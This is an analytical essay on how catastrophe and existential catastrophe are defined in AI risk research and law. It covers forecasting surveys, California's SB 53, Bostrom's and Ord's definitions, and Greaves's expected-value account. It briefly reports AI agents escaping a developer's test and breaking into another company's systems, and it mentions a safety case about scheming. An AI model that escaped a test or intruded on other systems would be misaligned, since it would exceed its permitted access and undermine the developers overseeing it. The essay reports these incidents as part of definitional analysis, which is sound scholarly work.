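# How catastrophe is defined in AI risk: thresholds, irreversibility and disputed boundaries

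## What a definition of catastrophe has to settle

In research on artificial intelligence and the laws that regulate it, "catastrophe" is the common word for the worst outcomes an AI system might cause or help to cause, such as a plague engineered with a chatbot's advice, a crippling attack on a power grid, or a regime that uses AI to stay in power permanently. Philosophers, forecasters, AI companies and legislators define it very differently. For the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or in some other way. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which people may recover, though risks of this kind lack a "single crisp definition", according to the review *Extinction of the human species*. Under a California statute of September 2025, a "catastrophic risk" can involve as few as 51 people dead or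 seriously injured.

### What hangs on the definition

The wording of a question can change a forecast as much as the choice of forecaster. The post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives results from a 2022 tournament between experts on various global dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A newspaper could truthfully report either the catastrophe or the extinction figure as "the risk", although the first is nine times the second for superforecasters.

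*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found a wider gap among 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups gave much closer estimates, 40% and 30%, for a looser set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years (a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction). This question also covered a longer period, so the change can't all be attributed to the looser definition.

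Rewording does not always change the answers this much. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of a 2023 survey of AI researchers randomly assigned variants of a question, one with a hundred-year limit, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" itself promotes the existential view of AI. Comparing the variants can't resolve that objection, since all of them asked about outcomes on that scale.

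A developer's definition of catastrophe determines what it has to prevent. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause "severe harm" by secretly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case did not define severe harm. The outside reviewers argued that nobody can review a safety claim without knowing what the system is supposed to be safe from, so they supplied their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

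The definition also determines which incidents developers must report to the authorities. California's 2025 statute, SB 53, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents", but most types of incident qualify only if someone has already been harmed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

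### Event and risk

A catastrophe is an event, while a risk is the chance that the event happens, or that chance combined with how bad the event would be. Writers often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a paper on pandemics whose authors assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that almost no such pandemic carries any risk of extinction, which is implausible. The authors presumably meant the chance of causing extinction itself.

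The distinction gets harder when one bad event may or may not lead to a worse one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a catastrophe (C) from a permanent endpoint such as extinction (E), and treats endpoints that arrive without the catastrophe as a separate branch. In the ordinary notation of probability:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)

The vertical bar means "given that". In an invented example that leaves out the second branch, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and one catastrophe in five becomes permanent, so the risk of a permanent endpoint is 2%. Better hospitals and food stores then prevent many of the recoverable catastrophes, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 4% and the risk of a permanent endpoint to 1.5%. The share of catastrophes that become permanent rises from 20% to 37.5%, so quoting only that share would suggest that things got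 worse, even though both risks fell.

A company that wants to state how much risk it will accept needs to specify both a severity and a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 0% on this criterion. The framework describes outcomes, such as a biological threat that "could cause millions of deaths", but gives no probabilities for them.

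### The choices

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists eleven dimensions of harm from an earlier taxonomy, including severity, geographic scale, reversibility and timeframe. A definition of AI catastrophe depends mostly on six choices.

A definition of catastrophe must first settle what to measure, usually deaths, money, value or control. The same event can score high on one measure and low on another. A software failure that destroys $5 billion of company records and hurts nobody, for example, is a huge financial loss but causes no deaths. Even a single measure needs further definition. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts both tangible and intangible property. In the EU's AI Act, "property" appears to mean physical objects, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates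 AI Incident Reporting*. The lost records would then count as property under SB 53 but probably not under the AI Act.

A definition also has to set a threshold for how much harm counts as catastrophic. Chin's example of a catastrophic harm is "several million fatalities". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people today, though it counts people "affected" rather than deaths. Its threshold is about 16 million times the 50 deaths in California's SB 53. Thresholds can also change during drafting. One analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a later one gives it as more than 50 deaths or the same amount of damage. An event with 51 to 100 deaths would meet the death threshold only in the later version.

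A通 threshold is hard to apply unless the definition also states the area and period over which to add up the harm. SB 53 counts harm from "a single incident", so ten separate accidents that killed forty people each would not reach its casualty threshold, although together they would kill 400. The 2022 tournament counted an AI catastrophe only if more than 10% of humans died within five years. A famine that killed a fifth of humanity at an even pace over twenty years would not qualify, because only about 5% would die in any five-year period.

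Definitions disagree about whether the loss must be irreversible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the possibility of eventual recovery part of what "catastrophic" means, while Bostrom and Ord require that the loss be permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) tests the permanence requirement with a deliberately unrealistic case. This century, a powerful sadist creates more people than would be expected to live after 2200, all of whom suffer torment for life. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world returns to normal. Measured by total value lost, this could be as bad as extinction, but a definition that requires permanence would exclude it. Greaves thinks that might be a good thing, because the cases that worry people in practice all involve lasting loss.

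A definition of catastrophe has to settle how much the AI must contribute to the harm. SB 53 requires that the developer's model "materially contribute", and it excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, such as a poison recipe that a chatbot provides but a library book also contains. A looser rule would count every disaster in which AI software was running in the background, which would eventually include almost every disaster as AI use spreads.

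The last choice is whether to judge an event by what was probable when it happened (*ex ante*) or by what followed (*ex post*). If a dictatorship took over the world with the help of AI and looked certain to last, but by luck collapsed after ten years, the takeover would be an existential catastrophe ex ante but not ex post. Greaves points out that on the ex post reading, nobody living through the takeover could be sure whether it was one. Even helping a stranger across the road could be an existential catastrophe on that reading, because tiny shifts in timing change which people are later born, and one of them might found a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome and no one would spend money on preventing such kindness.

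### Descriptions and values

Some definitions can be applied by counting, while applying others requires a view about what is good. Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, and gives as an example the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", though "premature" may itself involve a value judgment. A definition based on loss of value is plainly evaluative.

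The choice between a descriptive and an evaluative definition affects how people express ethical disagreements. Some people think human extinction would not be enormously bad, perhaps because they give suffering far more weight than happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. Under a descriptive definition, they would accept that extinction is an existential catastrophe but deny that existential catastrophes have to be so terrible. If the definition is evaluative, they would accept that all existential catastrophes are terrible, so they would deny that extinction is one. Greaves sees no clear advantage for the debate in either definition.

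Descriptive definitions are easier for an office that has to process reports, because officials can count deaths but cannot calculate the value of the future. Choosing how many deaths count as a catastrophe is still a value judgment. People also tend to write descriptive definitions by listing the cases they already believe are worst, and Greaves notes that anyone with different beliefs about the world may find that the list leaves out what matters.

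### Two kinds of error

A definition can produce false positives, by counting harmless cases as catastrophic, or false negatives, by missing catastrophic ones. Calling a result an error in either direction assumes that people can already recognise a catastrophe without the definition. Most people can in the case of extinction, but in disputed cases, what one side calls a false positive the other considers correct.

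Suppose a case has probability *p* of being catastrophic, missing a real catastrophe does harm M, and a false alarm does harm F. Raising the alarm has the lower expected harm when *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × F, or equivalently when *p* > F / (F + M). If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the alarm should go off at any probability above 0.1%. How cautious the rule should be therefore depends on who is using it and what happens after an alarm.

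A regulator who only wants information can set a wide reporting rule. Under SB 53, a report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, so filing one takes little work. Arnold and Llerena argue that if only massive damage or loss of life triggers a report, the government learns only what it would have learned from the news. They would widen the reporting duty as long as it stays light, and keep narrow categories for heavier demands. That seems right, though an agency with a small staff can still receive more trivial reports than it can handle.

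Engineers use the severity of a possible failure to help decide how much testing and how many safeguards a system needs. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case considered severity, exposure (how widely people use the system) and controllability (whether anyone can step in). A false negative on severity means that a dangerous system gets only the checks meant for a harmless one. False positives become a serious problem when an automatic detector has to apply the definition to everything a system does. If one action in a million is catastrophic and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real catastrophe, and the people on duty will stop reading the alerts.

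With either error, forecasters get a good answer to the wrong question. They also need questions that someone can settle afterwards, so they tend to use death counts, which can miss catastrophes in which few people die.

### Five test situations

Five situations serve to compare the definitions. Their facts are given, so that any disagreement about them is a disagreement about the rule.

- (A) Attackers with help from an AI system kill 60 people. Repairing the damage takes two years.
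- (B) A pandemic that AI made possible kills a tenth of humanity. Civilisation recovers within a century.
- (C) A dictatorship takes over the world with the backing of AI. It kills few people, and the chance that it will ever end is 1%. The situation adapts an example from Greaves, whose dictatorship has a "narrow escape hatch" of about the same size.
- (D) Over thirty years people hand more and more decisions to AI systems. They prosper, and they can no longer take the decisions back.
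- (E) AI agents leave the test in which their developer is running them and enter another company's computer systems. Nobody is injured and little is lost. The model for this one is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

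## Existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential

Philosophers who write about existential catastrophe measure a disaster by the future it prevents. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the first widely used definition of existential risk, and his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) revised it. Both definitions also determine which events count as existential catastrophes.

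| | 2002 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of life | would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" | "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" |
| Loss of prospects | would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" | "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" |
| Cell of Bostrom's grid | global and terminal | pan-generational and crushing |
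| Types | bangs, crunches, shrieks, whimpers | human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation, subsequent ruination |

The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves points out, humanity will inevitably die out eventually. For Bostrom, extinction is premature if it comes before "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. A civilisation that used its potential well and ended with the heat death of the universe would be a success. The word "desirable" makes explicit that the potential is for something good. The change from "curtail" to "destruction" also seems to raise the threshold, since an event could curtail humanity's prospects by a third without destroying them.

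Bostrom also changed his treatment of extinction. In 2002 he wrote that if it were better not to exist, collective suicide would not be an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that would be fairly benign under some theories of value. He made permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a question of fact rather than value. A peaceful, contented world that never got far beyond today's technology would therefore be an existential catastrophe. Only the other two types, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, require a value judgment. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but can achieve only a small part of the value it could have had. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them.

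In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He divides the outcomes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

### The grid of scope and severity

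Bostrom's definition accompanies a 2002 grid that sorts risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

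Bostrom counts an event as "terminal" if it kills its victims or leaves them "irreversibly crippled". For a single person, his examples of the second kind are severe brain injury and a life sentence. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and demotes violence on a planetary scale. Bostrom's 2002 paper says that an endurable risk can still be very serious, so the objection has more force against his "maxipok" rule of thumb than against the grid. The rule tells people who want to help humanity as a whole to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and anyone who follows it will put endurable disasters second, except where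 they make an existential one more likely.

The 2013 grid has five levels of scope and three of severity. The two levels of scope above "global" are "trans-generational" (affecting humanity for many generations) and "pan-generational" (affecting all or almost all future generations). Severity runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. An existential risk is at least pan-generational and at least crushing. Bostrom says "at least" because worse outcomes are conceivable, such as fates worse than death.

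Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, criticised a 2008 version of the grid in which existential risks were "transgenerational" and terminal. Torres argued that the scope axis mixes space and time. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how widely a harm spreads, while "transgenerational" describes how long it lasts, so a harm can be both personal and transgenerational, as when a person passes a survivable mutation on to descendants. The bombing of Hiroshima was local, but its effects have lasted several generations. Torres would give space and time separate axes and call a risk existential if it is global, transgenerational and terminal.

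Bostrom does not seem to have replied to this directly. His 2013 grid distinguishes harm to many generations from harm to all of them, but it keeps space and time on one axis. This has little effect on the existential cell, because the top two levels refer to humanity as a whole and so exclude the family with the mutation. Ageing is harder to classify because it kills people in every generation, so the grid, taken literally, puts it in the existential cell even though humanity continues. Torres deals with this by distinguishing individuals from the population, which continues to exist even though ageing kills every individual in it.

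### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. Convergence Analysis similarly takes Ord's definition to cover humanity's "descendants". The meaning is broad because people might evolve, or alter themselves with technology, into a different species, and this could be good. Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out such changes could be an existential catastrophe.

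Torres asks whether the broad meaning would count surviving chimpanzees as humanity after a volcanic winter. A note in Bostrom's 2013 paper had already answered this by limiting "intelligent" life to beings capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.

Torres also describes two cases that challenge different definitions. In one, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and more altruistic species. This would be a catastrophe under a definition based on the survival of *Homo sapiens*, which seems wrong. In the other, someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. Copies of it become superintelligent, kill everyone, settle the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth survives and flourishes, so the murder of the entire human race seems not to count as a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

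Torres's tentative solution is to define the victims as the current population or any future population "that we care about". This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but the result then depends on who "we" are. The extremist's fellow believers might care about the new population. Bostrom could instead call the second case a flawed realisation. His example of one is a rich civilisation of machines without conscious experience, where nobody can enjoy the wealth. But Torres's conquerors are conscious and happy, so Bostrom would have to argue that their future still lacks most of what makes a future valuable.

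### How much, for how long and how suddenly

Ord left the thresholds vague on purpose. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he describes a catastrophe after which "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A 60% loss would meet the first condition but not the second. Convergence Analysis prefers the stricter reading, in which an event must destroy "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, and puts smaller lasting losses in a separate class.

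Those smaller losses could still be enormous. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, the future could hold at least 10 quadrillion lives of normal length. Losing 40% of them would not be an existential catastrophe on the strict reading, even though it would mean four quadrillion fewer lives, about half a million times the number of people alive today.

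It is also unclear what quantity the percentage refers to. Ord chose not to define exactly how the possible futures determine humanity's potential, a gap that Greaves tries to fill with expected value. Torres argues that no facts can settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist may associate it with technology and growth, while an anarcho-primitivist may think that people fulfil their potential by returning to hunting and gathering. *Democratising Risk* argues more broadly that ambiguous definitions in this field often hide moral and empirical assumptions.

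Bostrom accepts that the concept depends partly on values, and one of his examples shows how much they can matter. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to an excellent "posthuman" world would be a major existential risk if it took eighty years, because almost everyone alive today would die before it was complete. Bostrom leaves open whether to accept that premise. He thinks other cases are uncontroversial, such as a small population living in misery in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused.

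The requirement that the loss be "permanent" raises two problems. Taken literally, it excludes any disaster from which humanity might conceivably recover, so Ord also counts cases with "some remote chance of recovery". Torres objects that it also excludes a civilisation that stays crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. Bostrom, though, considers a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the future that would follow.

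According to *The precipice*, the expansion of the universe reduces the number of galaxies humanity could ever reach by about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, a delay of a million years would put 0.02% of them out of reach, and a delay of a billion years roughly 20%. Anyone who values the future mainly for its size can therefore treat Torres's shorter delays as minor, while someone who cares more about the people living through the delay will find it strange to call a million years of ruin temporary.

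The loss can be gradual. The 2002 category of "whimpers" covers civilisations that lose what people value "gradually but irrevocably". Ord dates a slow catastrophe to the point of no return, so he would place the existential catastrophe in this century if this century's emissions made a later climate disaster unavoidable. He would also count an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress as an existential catastrophe, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's prospects. People might choose such a future, such as one that never recognises some serious injustice. The definition can therefore cover a slow loss of human influence over AI systems. People living through such a catastrophe might not notice it.

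### Collapse and recovery

The hardest cases to classify are those in which civilisation collapses but some people survive. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse is existential only if it is global and irreversible.

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. This depends on the survivors rebuilding, since otherwise the first war would also destroy most of humanity's future.

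In 2002 Bostrom was unsure that civilisation would recover from a collapse, because it may already have used up the resources that are easiest to extract. By 2013 he thought one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, and that anyone predicting a permanent collapse needed to explain what would stop them. The loss of some critical resource might stop them, or a discovery that let tiny groups bring down civilisation and could not be eradicated. He found an endless cycle of collapses less plausible, because the cause would have to be strong enough to destroy each civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and every later civilisation would have to fail to learn how to avoid it.

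The philosopher Will MacAskill is also fairly optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future*. A Happier World, a video series that summarises the book, considers a disaster that kills 99% of people. The population would fall to 80 million, its level in 2500 BC, but the survivors would have tools, buildings and knowledge that nobody had then. Some would know how to farm, and some would probably be engineers or chemists. The summary concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though returning to the present level could take centuries.

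The historical evidence that humanity would recover from a collapse is encouraging but thin. The Black Death killed about a tenth of the world's population, and Europe regained its earlier numbers within two centuries. Hiroshima regained its own within a decade of the atomic bomb. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and no known collapse has killed more than 20% of humanity, so there is no close historical parallel to losing 99%.

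The forum essay *Irrecoverable collapse* gives reasons to doubt that humanity would recover from a collapse. Drawing on work by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears and by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, it argues that populations do not automatically grow as they have in recent centuries. Technological progress also depends on the number of people, so a small population might neither grow nor invent much. The essay adds that the Scientific Revolution may have been luck. *Population After a Catastrophe* examines three models of population growth and also concludes that a full recovery from a major global catastrophe is unlikely.

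Energy is another difficulty. The first industrial economies had coal that was easy to reach, and A Happier World concedes in its summary that 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise without it. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* compares resources to apples on a tree, where each civilisation picks the lowest ones and so makes it harder for the next to start again.

These arguments seem stronger against a quick recovery than against any recovery. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, survivors could fail many times and still recover, although a small population would also have many chances to die out. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* calls the question neglected, even though opinions about it already influence where large amounts of money and talent go.

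Whether a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors would rebuild, which is an unsettled empirical question. Suppose two people agree that a war would kill 99% of humanity, but one gives the survivors a 95% chance of rebuilding and the other gives them 5%. The first would call the war a global catastrophe and the second would call it an existential one, even if they agreed about everything that would happen in the following century.

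Rebuilding after a collapse may also not be enough to preserve humanity's potential. In a comment on A Happier World's script, Haydn Belfield summarised the conclusion of his chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be permanent, though neither can be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

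### Situations B and C

Bostrom and Ord would both classify situation B, the pandemic from which civilisation recovers within a century, as a global catastrophe. A century's delay would reduce the number of galaxies within reach by only about one fifty-millionth, based on the figure in *The precipice*.

The answer is less clear if "recovers" refers only to population and industry. Suppose the pandemic discredits democratic government, and harsher regimes permanently govern the rebuilt world. Humanity would then have recovered its population and technology but lost some of its potential. The definition does not specify how much worse the new institutions must be for the pandemic to count as existential.

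In situation C, the dictatorship has a 1% chance of ever ending. Ord counts humanity's potential as lost even if a remote chance of recovery remains, and 1% surely counts as remote. Potential therefore can't mean the best future that is still possible, because a 1% chance would preserve that. Ord gives no cut-off for "remote", however, so a dictatorship with a 20% chance of ending would be a borderline case.

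Whether situation C is an existential catastrophe also depends on what the dictatorship does with its power. If it permanently blocks technological progress, C meets Bostrom's definition regardless of the quality of life. If it allows progress and reaches technological maturity, someone has to judge how much of the possible value it achieves. A regime that tortures its subjects forever would clearly qualify. One that denies people a vote but gives trillions of them long and happy lives might not, and the description of C fits both.

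## Existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Whether a dictatorship with a small chance of ending has destroyed humanity's potential depends on how small a chance counts as remote. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) avoids this problem by treating the loss as a matter of degree. It defines an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value weights each possible future by its probability, so a 1% chance of a good future is worth 1% as much as the certainty of that future. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2024, in *The Monist*) compares this definition with its rivals and works out what "expected" and "causes" have to mean.

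### From extinction to expected value

Greaves begins with the simplest definition, under which only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe. Like Bostrom, she counts successor species as part of humanity. In her view, even a takeover by non-conscious AI followed by human extinction need not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create many other beings with good lives.

However it is worded, the extinction rule leaves out disasters that seem about as bad as extinction. A nuclear war could leave a small population at subsistence level for the rest of its history. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. The rule can also misdate a catastrophe. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, an inescapable totalitarian regime rules the world for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture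 and everyone dies. Under the extinction rule, only the eruption counts as the catastrophe, though most of the loss came with the regime.

Greaves therefore looks for a rule that covers any event about as bad as premature extinction. One candidate is an *ex post* rule, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this rule, helping someone across a road could count as one.

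Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths were part of the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, would exclude the road crossing, but extinction would hardly qualify either, because most of the loss from extinction is the long future that never happens. One could instead require the chain of causes to be predictable, or at least robust to small changes in circumstances. Such a rule is already close to an *ex ante* rule, so Greaves thinks it more natural to use expected value from the start.

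She still considers the ex post rule reasonable. Under either rule, risk concerns what is probable beforehand, so anyone who makes a probably permanent dictatorship less likely reduces existential risk.

### The inequality

Greaves's definition compares two drops in expected value:

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

Here EV is the expected value of the future before taking the event C into account, and EV(C) is the expected value if C happens. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and α is a fraction below 1. C is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than α times as much as X would. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says 50% would also be reasonable. She considers some arbitrariness appropriate because the concept is vague.

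Greaves's rule measures a loss against what extinction would remove, so it leaves out value that doesn't depend on humanity. Suppose that happy aliens elsewhere contribute 1,000 units of value whatever people do, and that humanity's future adds 61 more in expectation. An event that lowers the total from 1,061 to 1,006 removes only 5% of the total, but 90% of what extinction would remove.

An invented example shows how the rule works. A good future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship 5 and extinction 0. On a hopeful outlook, the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so expected value is 61. On a bleak outlook, they are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so expected value is 13.5. A dictatorship then takes over, and escaping it would lead to the good future. With a 1% chance of escape, expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. With a 5% chance, it is 9.75.

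| Outlook beforehand | Chance of escape | Expected value before and after | Share lost | Catastrophe if α = 0.5? | Catastrophe if α = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 1% | 61 → 5.95 | 90% | Yes | Yes, barely |
| Hopeful | 5% | 61 → 9.75 | 84% | Yes | No |
| Bleak | 1% | 13.5 → 5.95 | 56% | Yes | No |
| Bleak | 5% | 13.5 → 9.75 | 28% | No | No |

The first row is situation C, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of ending. On the hopeful outlook, the rule replaces Ord's "remote" chance of recovery with a number. A dictatorship counts if its chance of ending is below about 1.2% for α = 0.9, or below about 27% for α = 0.5. These cut-offs are only as reliable as the values used to calculate them. If life under the dictatorship were worth 40 instead of 5, no such regime would count at α = 0.9, even a permanent one.

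The results in the bleak rows are harder to accept. The same dictatorship removes a smaller share of expected value there because the future was already likely to be poor. At α = 0.9, even an inescapable dictatorship would not count as an existential catastrophe on the bleak outlook, since it would remove only 63% of expected value. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) identifies the cause of this problem, which is that a definition based on expected value needs premises about how good the future is currently expected to be.

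A defender of the definition can correctly reply that the takeover is a smaller loss on the bleak outlook, at 7.55 units, than on the hopeful one, at 55.05. But extinction always counts as an existential catastrophe, because the rule uses it as the benchmark. On the bleak outlook, extinction is a loss of 13.5 units, about a quarter of the loss from the takeover on the hopeful outlook. Two people can therefore both call an event an existential catastrophe and mean losses of very different sizes.

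Most of the expected value might lie in a future that is unlikely to happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth 10,000 and a 99% chance of one worth 10. An event that rules out the first lowers expected value from 109.9 to 10, a loss of 91%, even though the second future would probably have happened anyway. A commenter in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* doubted that this should count as a catastrophe. The reply was that a small chance of settling the galaxy, carrying much of the expected value, is exactly what Bostrom had in mind.

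### Catastrophes and evidence of catastrophes

An event can change expected value only by changing probabilities, so a definition based on lost expected value must specify which probabilities it uses and how the event changes them. Greaves mostly uses evidential probabilities, which measure how likely something is given a person's evidence.

We can't identify an existential catastrophe just by tracking whether people's expectations fall after an event. Extinction leaves nobody to have expectations. A dictatorship can be permanent while its subjects reasonably believe they will overthrow it. If they discover years later that they can't, their expectations collapse then, although the catastrophe happened long before.

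One can instead suppose that the event happens and recalculate the expected value. The standard way to do this is conditioning, which discards the possibilities in which the event doesn't happen and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Greaves tests conditioning on a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, life becomes grim for most people, and a resistance movement forms. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the regime's inner core knows this. Is it an existential catastrophe when other people find out?

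Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the discovery people give a 90% chance to an overthrow that leads to a future worth 100, and a 10% chance to a permanent regime worth 5. The expected value is 90.5. If the discovery is reliable, the regime is almost certainly permanent given that evidence, and the expected value falls to about 5, a loss of 94%. The discovery itself therefore counts as an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition, though Greaves would prefer to call it evidence of one.

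She gets that result with another operation, *counterfactual imaging*. For each possibility in which the discovery doesn't happen, it works out what would follow if the discovery did happen and the earlier facts stayed the same. Finding evidence doesn't make a regime permanent, so if the regime can fall, people who found "proof" that it was permanent would have been misled. The 90% chance that the regime can fall therefore moves to possibilities in which the evidence is misleading, the chance of a permanent regime stays at 10%, and expected value stays at 90.5. If the false proof led the resistance to give up, imaging would include that harm, because the discovery would have caused it.

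The same distinction appears in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A person may take a closed box alone or together with a second box that contains a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a fortune in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the fortune is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning on the choice favours taking one box, while imaging favours taking both.

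The problem of bad news had come up in the 2015 discussion, when one participant pointed out that learning of a comet heading for Earth would drastically lower expected value, and so would seem to be a catastrophe in itself. Another said that, by that logic, people should avoid looking into existential risks. One of the two authors replied that they had specified objective probabilities for this reason, and suggested that these could be roughly understood as something like an average over the views of many hypothetical observers.

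Greaves does not think conditioning would lead anyone to waste money on preventing discoveries. People can't reduce their chance of finding out that a regime is permanent without also reducing their chance of getting good news about it. The choice between conditioning and imaging matters more for events such as situation E, in which AI agents break into another company's systems and do little damage. The breach might be strong evidence that AI is harder to control than people had thought. Someone who conditioned on it could find a large drop in expected value and call a nearly harmless incident an existential catastrophe. Imaging counts only the effects of the breach, which might even raise expected value if they included companies taking more care.

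Both methods have trouble with catastrophes that have already happened. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known this since. By 2023 its probability is 1, so neither conditioning nor imaging on it changes the expected value, and the dictatorship seems not to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves replies that one should use the probabilities from before it began. She adds that theories of scientific evidence face the same difficulty with facts that scientists knew before they had a theory to explain them, and that a solution there would probably work here too.

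The alternative is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. An existential catastrophe then occurs between two dates if the expected value of the future, calculated from the chances at each date, falls by a large fraction of what was at stake at the first date. In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery drops when the regime becomes permanent, and the later discovery doesn't lower it further, so imaging isn't needed.

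The chances of fundamental physics are unsuitable, however, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always has a probability of 1 and no event ever lowers expected value. Greaves therefore considers the chances people use to describe the world at a larger scale, like the one-half chance that a fair coin lands heads. President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even" can make sense whether or not physics is deterministic. But chemistry, psychology and the social sciences all describe the world at a larger scale than fundamental physics, and it is unclear which of them should supply the chances. For this reason, Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities and imaging, though she thinks others could reasonably choose differently.

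### Potential and permanence

Greaves argues that the best reading of "potential" makes Bostrom's and Ord's definitions about expected value. If potential meant the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing could reduce it. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in place. Her more practical example is "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", the model for situation C, where a 1% chance of escaping the dictatorship leaves the best possible future as good as before. Excluding possibilities that are too unlikely to be realistic would already bring in probabilities.

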